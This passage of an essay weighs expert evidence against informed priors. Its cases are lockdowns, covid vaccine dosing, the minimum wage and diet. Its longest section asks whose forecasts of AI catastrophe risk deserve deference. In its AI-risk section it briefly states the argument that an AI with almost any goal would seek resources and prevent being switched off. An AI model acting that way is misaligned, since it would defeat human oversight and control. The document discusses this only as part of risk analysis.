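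Halstead's argument about lockdowns has the same form. Closing a crowded pub must prevent some infections, but comparisons between countries detect this poorly because governments lock down hardest where outbreaks are worst. His opponents here were a minority. In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the research on pandemic restrictions and concluded that strict combinations of them clearly reduced transmission. Critics pointed out that most of this research was observational and that the review did not weigh the restrictions' downsides. In *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke estimated that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced covid deaths by only about 3%, though other researchers objected to their choice of studies.

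The germ theory of disease implies that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, but we can't use it to work out how many contacts lockdown laws prevented beyond those that frightened people were already avoiding. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone-location data to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. They found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and that legal orders explained only 7 of them. Halstead was right that lockdowns have an effect, but most of the serious disagreement is about its size.

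### The vaccine cases

In January 2021 Britain extended the gap between vaccine doses to as much as 12 weeks so that more people could get a first dose quickly. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the WHO objected. Halstead thought it would be very surprising if a later second dose made protection collapse, given what we know about other vaccines and the immune system. He repeated a joke by Rob Wiblin, another effective altruist, that the trial hadn't tested whether people would turn into unicorns either.

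However, Halstead wrongly says that the AstraZeneca trial tested a 21-day gap. That was Pfizer's schedule, and the BMA was objecting to the delay for Pfizer's vaccine. The gap varied widely in the AstraZeneca trials because the plan changed and manufacturing was slow. BioPharma-Reporter's *UK doctors ask for ‘urgent review’ of COVID-19 vaccine second dose delay* (2021) gives a median gap of 69 days for the British participants who received two full doses and 36 days for those in Brazil. So there was already some direct evidence about long gaps for AstraZeneca's vaccine, but Halstead's argument had to rest on the prior for Pfizer's.

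Of Halstead's examples, the BMA's argument is the purest case of myopic empiricism. The BMA's chair, Chaand Nagpaul, accepted that protection would obviously not vanish after six weeks but added, "We should not be extrapolating data when we don't have it" (BBC News, *Covid*).

Other experts were willing to extrapolate. Britain's vaccine committee, its four chief medical officers and the Royal Pharmaceutical Society supported the longer gap, while the American and European agencies set a limit of six weeks, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *RPS maintains support for up to 12-week dosing interval between COVID-19 vaccines*. The British committee reasoned much as Halstead recommends. It used modelling and experience with other vaccines, and recalculated Pfizer's results, according to *Immunogenicity of standard and extended dosing intervals of BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine*. Pfizer had reported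 52% efficacy after one dose, but this counted infections from the first two weeks, before the vaccine had had time to work. The committee excluded those infections and got 89%. A modest person who deferred to the committee would have reached Halstead's conclusion without needing a prior about immunology.

The later evidence favours the long gap. *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose* (Voysey, Costa Clemens and colleagues, 2021) pooled AstraZeneca trials with 17,178 participants in the main analysis. Two full doses were 81.3% effective when given at least 12 weeks apart and 55.1% effective when given less than six weeks apart. The trials did not assign the gaps at random, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the long gap's advantage may be smaller than it looks. But a single dose was 76% effective from day 22 to day 90, with no sign of fading.

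*Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* (Amirthalingam, Lopez Bernal and colleagues, 2021) measured antibodies after the second Pfizer dose. Levels were about ten times higher when the doses were 65 to 84 days apart than when they were 19 to 29 days apart. The study also compared vaccination among people who tested positive and negative for covid, and found better protection with gaps of more than 45 days in every age group.

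Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, estimated that the delay prevented 32,000 to 72,000 hospital admissions and 4,000 to 9,000 deaths in England by September 2021. Their model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same with more patients in hospital, which they admit is unlikely. The advantage also depends on the virus. *Deviation from the recommended schedule*, another modelling study, suggests that early gains may not last if one dose protects weakly against infection, and Britain shortened the gap to eight weeks when the Delta variant arrived. Still, this is Halstead's clearest success, because the prior implied only that delay would do little harm, and delay turned out to improve the eventual protection.

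He was also right about the AstraZeneca vaccine's efficacy in people over 65. Almost half of EU countries had refused to give it to them, partly because the first trials included too few people that age. Halstead argued that a vaccine that works well at 60 would not fail at 70, because immune systems are similar enough across ages. The European Medicines Agency and the WHO had made a similar judgement and supported its use in all adults, so again the experts were divided.

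Amirthalingam and colleagues found that a single dose was 55% effective at ages 65 to 79 after 28 days, compared with 50% at ages 50 to 64. In people over 80 it was 43% effective, with a wide margin of error, and two doses were at least 80% effective with the recommended gaps between them. In 2021, Ann Falsey, Magdalena Sobieszczyk and colleagues published a large trial, mainly in the United States, that found 74% efficacy overall and 84% in people aged 65 and over.

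A commenter on the post pointed out that trials test safety as well as efficacy. Perhaps some experts were worried about side effects in older people but preferred to talk about efficacy, and a few deaths from a vaccine could cause a major backlash. Weeks later, doctors linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. Germany and France had at first kept the vaccine from the over-65s, but they then restricted it to older adults because the risk was higher in younger people.

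Neither Halstead's prior nor the early trials could have revealed the clotting risk. Voysey and colleagues report safety data on 12,282 vaccinated people. A side effect that never appears in a group that size could still affect as many as 1 in 4,000 people, and the clots affected roughly one or two in every 100,000. Knowing that immune systems are similar helps predict whether a vaccine works, but is little help in predicting a new and very rare reaction.

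### The minimum wage

Halstead's 98% prior rests on the law of demand. Economists became less confident about applying that law to wages after David Card and Alan Krueger published *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. Card and Krueger telephoned 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change and found that employment in New Jersey had risen relative to Pennsylvania.

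Halstead mentions the telephoning as a sign of how weak this research is. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from some of the restaurants and found that employment had fallen. Card and Krueger then went to official employment records and found little change. That dispute was never fully settled, but economists have since studied many more minimum-wage increases. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues examined 138 state increases. After these increases, jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, and about as many appeared at or just above it.

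Two reviews of the research seem to disagree, but they can both be right because one looked at the direction of the effects and the other at their size. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) found that 79% of the estimates from American studies were negative, which supports Halstead's belief that most studies find an effect. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Ben Zipperer (2024) found a median estimate of −0.13, so if a higher minimum raises the average pay of affected workers by 10%, employment among them falls by 1.3%, and together they still earn nearly 9% more. Minimum wages probably do reduce employment a little on average, but the economists who doubted large losses were probably right.

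Halstead's explanation has done worse than his prediction. He said employers obviously lacked monopsony power. A firm with such power might employ ten people at $12 an hour and have to offer $13 to attract an eleventh. It must then pay everyone $13, so the new worker adds $23 an hour to its costs, and it won't hire someone who produces $18 worth of goods an hour. If the law already requires $13, the eleventh worker adds only $13, and the firm hires them. A minimum wage can therefore raise employment if it isn't set too high.

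Employers do seem to have this power in some markets. Dube, Jeff Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, studied Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people choose small paid tasks from many employers. Even there, an employer who cut pay by 10% lost only about 1% of the labor workers offered. José Azar, Emiliano Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2024) found that minimum wages reduced employment less where fewer firms competed for workers, and may have raised it where competition was weakest. Monopsony is too common to dismiss as Halstead did, though these studies don't show that it is universal.

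He made a better argument in the comments, where he cited a randomised experiment and pointed out that employers may cut hours instead of jobs. Studies that count jobs will miss this. John Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, describes such an experiment in an online labour market, where the platform randomly assigned different minimum hourly wages to employers. Those with a minimum hired only slightly fewer people but bought far fewer hours of work, and they chose more productive workers. This supports the claim in the comments about demand for labour. The implications for a whole state are less clear, because every competitor there has to pay the same minimum and employers can't all hire the best workers.

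His other evidence from a neighbouring field was the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when a huge number of Cubans arrived in Miami and local wages hardly moved. If employers could absorb so many workers without a fall in wages, demand for labour must respond strongly to wages, and a minimum wage should destroy many jobs. But the finding comes from another observational study by Card. George Borjas later re-examined the data and found large falls in wages for men who had not finished high school, and other economists have disputed his result. So Halstead's prior rests partly on research that is no more secure than the studies he uses it to discount.

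In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at big fast-food chains from $16 to $20, which provided a test closer to the large increases that Halstead wanted. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at Berkeley, found that average pay rose by 8% or 9% and that employment did not fall. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer found in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (2025) that employment fell by about 3% relative to the rest of the country, or some 18,000 jobs. If pay rose as much as Reich and Sosinskiy report, that loss implies an elasticity between −0.3 and −0.4, two or three times the median in Dube and Zipperer's review. Even on that estimate, affected workers as a group earned more than before.

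### Light drinking and diet

Heavy drinking in pregnancy harms babies, and Halstead infers that light drinking probably harms them slightly. He thinks some studies find no harm because the effect is too small for them to detect. If 10% of babies are born unusually small and light drinking raises this to 10.8%, a study would need about 23,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the groups were otherwise alike. But light drinkers are often richer and better educated than women who don't drink, which can hide some of the harm.

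Loubaba Mamluk, Hannah Edwards and colleagues (2017) pooled the available studies and found an effect of about this size. Women who drank up to four British units a week (about two pints of ordinary beer) had 8% higher odds of a small baby than women who drank nothing. Briana Lees, Louise Mewton and colleagues (2020) compared 9,719 American children aged nine and ten and found more psychological and attention problems in those exposed to alcohol before birth, including at fairly low levels. Both results are what you would expect from Halstead's prior, but they could still reflect other differences between the mothers, and they don't rule out that some low level of drinking is harmless.

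One commenter doubted that this was a conflict between evidence and priors, and suspected that people meant different things by "safe". Halstead replied that Emily Oster, the economist whose book on pregnancy he was criticising, claims that small amounts of alcohol have no effect, not that the effect is small enough to accept. But he cites her as saying there is "little evidence" of harm from one or two drinks a week, which could be true even if there is some harm. He also said that drinking obviously isn't worth the risk. That depends on how much someone values a drink, which no study or prior about biology can settle.

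In nutrition, the experts Halstead criticises make claims that are too strong rather than too weak. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis took pooled results from cohort studies, which follow people who choose their own diets, and calculated that if the associations were causal and lasted a lifetime, eating twelve hazelnuts a day would add twelve years to your life and eating an egg a day would take away six. Halstead trusts an informed common-sense prior over results like these, but he is also siding with one expert against others.

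Cohort studies look better in a direct comparison with randomised trials. Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2021) matched pooled results from both kinds of study for 97 questions about diet and health. The risk ratios from the trials were on average only 9% higher than those from the cohorts. But many of the comparisons concerned vitamins and other supplements, which are much easier to test in a trial than a lifetime of eating eggs. The results also agreed only loosely on any single question, with the ratio between them expected to fall anywhere from 0.81 to 1.46. A cohort study that links a food to a 10% higher risk of disease is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Halstead's advice to stay near your prior is sound for most claims of that size.

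## Whose opinion to weigh on AI risk

Halstead was already using AI risk as an example against modesty in 2017, in the comments under Lewis's essay. He wrote that effective altruists disagreed about it with a consensus of AI researchers and other intelligent people. He had found many of the researchers' arguments very weak, and they had barely changed his credence. Modesty would have moved him towards their view anyway, so he proposed to stop treating them as peers on this question. Lewis saw nothing wrong with moving towards the more sceptical researchers, since people usually do better following experts than amateurs. Yet in the same discussion he called AI the rationalists' one big win, which they might well have missed if they had taken his advice. Lewis can reply that a good policy sometimes gives bad results. He also allowed people to investigate an unpopular idea without believing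 it, which might have been enough in this case.

Another commenter doubted that there was much disagreement to explain, citing *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median AI researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. On this reading, the researchers and the effective altruists believed similar things, but the researchers were more inclined to ignore risks below about 10%. If so, you could defer to the researchers about the probability and still disagree about how much a 5% chance of such an outcome matters, since they aren't experts on that.

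Halstead later admitted, in a comment under *How modest should you be?*, that he had used AI researchers as the authorities on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. He now thought that their success in research did not show that they could predict how AI would develop over decades, and he doubted that deferring to them was the right way to be modest. The obvious alternatives are forecasters with proven records, people who work on AI safety, and the heads of AI companies.

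### AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% for this happening because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but someone who defers to "the researchers" gets a risk estimate twice as high from the second question as from the first.

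Their timelines depend even more on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. In a survey a year earlier, the first date had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns of selection effects, since people who go into AI may be unusually optimistic about how far it can go.

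The newest large survey, from December 2024, covers more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. An error of 28 years on a forecast less than two years old supports Halstead's doubts about researchers as forecasters. But they underestimated AI progress, so the error doesn't help anyone who cites them to show that powerful AI is far away.

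### Forecasters with proven records

Superforecasters earned that name mostly by accurately forecasting geopolitical events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. If only past accuracy mattered, someone inclined to defer would accept the superforecasters' figure.

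The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts that have since come due and finds that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. On three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

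On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, a Bayesian would multiply these ratios, and one who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended heavily on whether language models would keep improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the right ratio may not be much above 4 to 1.

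Even that ratio concerns only AI progress. Across all 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from hydrogen to nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero. So the tournament gives little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

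The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. According to its *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists make much the same predictions, so choosing which of these professions to defer to would hardly change your view. Reading the questions carefully matters more. The first report said that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but they had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick that scenario as the closest match to events. An expert who was sure that 23% would pick it and one who was only guessing would both have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, but anyone who had already adopted 23% as the chance of rapid progress was deferring to a probability that no expert had given.

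In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters said 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's experts also predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier round, experts expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and a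 model did so soon after that survey closed.

This affects how to read the panel's risk estimates, because they depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

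| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts put the risk at 2% by 2050 without assuming either slow or rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If those were the only two possibilities, their estimates of 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). Suppose you accept their figures for each scenario but raise the chance of rapid progress to 75% because they keep underestimating how fast AI will advance. Your estimate would double to 4%. Reaching 20% would also require disagreeing with them about what happens once AI is powerful.

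The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people tried to resolve that disagreement. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The two groups seem to disagree less about whether advanced AI is dangerous than about how soon the danger will arrive and how well people will cope with it this century.

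### Safety specialists and company leaders

People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in the field, gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They expected human-level AI around 2033. People in this field have thought most about the question, but they also found the danger plausible enough to make a career of it. Lewis discounts the views of theist philosophers of religion because of the same kind of selection.

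Some of them have a good record on the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI automating its own development within about two years, which many readers thought absurdly fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that rate, three years of the scenario take four years, a much smaller error than the researchers made about mathematics. Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

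Company leaders make the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed and marks four as misses, including Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is kinder, and thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The two verdicts are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Someone choosing a timeline can easily correct for a small, regular delay.

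At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. His forecast hardly needs correcting, since a rival, OpenAI, published its solution to one about twenty months later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland says his own estimate depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. He settled on a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median of the panel's experts. Some of the others may have been more cautious because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years before recognising a solution.

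AI company leaders see models that outsiders haven't seen, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also raise money by promising rapid progress, and outsiders can't check their claims about unreleased work. Their views on risk are even harder to use. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, but he told Axios in September 2025 that things might go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Comparing his 25% with the panel's 2% therefore exaggerates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

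AI models are becoming another source of opinion to weigh. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing their estimates of catastrophic risk. But the institute's tournament found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, and I see no obvious reason to expect one in AI models. The models were also trained on human writing about AI risk, so their estimates aren't independent of human opinion.

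### Evidence against the risk, or no evidence

Readers can apply the test in Halstead's *Deference for Bayesians* to estimates of AI risk, though the piece is not about that topic. A low estimate could have the same defect as the early advice on masks, which treated a lack of good trials as a reason for doubt. No study could have shown AI causing human extinction, whether or not the danger is real, so a Bayesian should learn nothing from the absence of such a study.

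Some of the panel's low estimates pass this test. Some panellists explained that they expected smaller AI disasters to provoke protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. The panellists who expected new rules may be wrong about how governments will react, but they are giving a reason to think the risk is low, which can't fairly be called myopic empiricism.

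In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn of the same defect in government policy. They argue that a high standard of proof biases policy toward harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. The paper recommends rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to assess risks and report what they find. Governments can justify these rules without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

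Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) criticize the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so they regard the published numbers as little more than feelings. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, and should prefer measures that help even if the risk is negligible. The rules that Casper and his co-authors want could qualify, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. They conflict mainly over burdensome restrictions, where it matters a lot whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether to allow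 development, and allowing it is sensible only if the risk is low enough.

The test applies equally to high estimates. The usual theoretical argument for AI risk is that a system with almost any goal would be better able to achieve it by gaining resources and preventing people from switching the system off. This is the same kind of evidence as the law of demand, which was a better guide to the direction of the minimum wage's effect than to its size. The argument about goals is a good reason not to put the risk at one in a million, but it isn't enough to decide between 2% and 25%. The size of the risk also depends on how companies train their systems, whether they notice problems in time, and how people respond. Someone who gets to 90% from the argument about goals alone is also leaving out relevant evidence.

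### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging opinions is also unreliable when some people have already deferred to others. Lewis illustrates this with the two people who disagree about the oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A third person, Charlie, looks at the tree and also arrives at 0.4, so the average is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 in deference to Adam, Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. He has then counted Adam's original credence one and a half times and Beatrice's only half.

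The problem gets worse with more people. If a fourth person also thinks 0.4 and averages that with the three credences already announced, the result is 0.6 again, and the same happens with each person up to the hundredth. Ninety-nine of the hundred would have said 0.4 if nobody had asked them to be modest, and the average of all their first opinions is 0.404. Yet an outsider finds nearly everyone agreeing on 0.6, because Adam has half the influence on the group just from speaking first.

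Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two estimates of how likely a claim is, one from their own reading of the evidence and one adjusted for everybody else's views. They should act on the second but usually publish the first, because that is the one others can safely average. But incentives discourage this. When a commenter simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, individuals gained from deferring heavily to the average so far, while the crowd took longer to reach the right answer.

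Estimates of AI timelines in effective altruism can easily seem more independent than they are. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, later gave roughly even odds of it by 2060, but he drew heavily on her report, so a reader who knew both dates had much less evidence than two independent estimates would provide. More recently, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked public forecasters and found that every one who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding to the same impressive new models, which would be a good reason to revise. But if some of them moved because others had, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and an outsider can't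 easily tell which happened.

In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell argues that you should give your own community's unusual belief extra weight if you know its members started with ordinary views and changed them because of research, and less weight if they believed it from the start. He imagines that half the population starts with a credence of 1/3 in some claim and the other half with 1/2. A researcher then announces a credence of 1/2. She may have started at 1/3 and found good evidence, or started at 1/2 and found nothing. In his example the second is eight times as likely, so an outsider who doesn't know where she started should raise their credence by only about two percentage points, while a friend who knows she started at 1/3 should raise theirs by about seventeen.

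Trammell would give effective altruists' views on AI risk only slightly more weight than other people's, because many of them were worried before there was much research, and newcomers who found the idea crazy tended to leave. He gives them significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he and others he knows began with typical views and changed them after studying the question. He also rejects a common excuse for ignoring sceptics such as Mark Zuckerberg, that they haven't studied the arguments as Yudkowsky has. Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky is worried and still isn't persuaded, which is some evidence against the worry.

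One commenter objected that a community's starting assumptions can prove reliable. Effective altruists have always been unusually open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and several of those ideas have come true in the past decade. That openness has led to better predictions of AI progress than most experts' caution. This record is weaker support for a high estimate of the risk, since a person can be right that powerful AI is coming soon and wrong about whether anyone will be able to control it.
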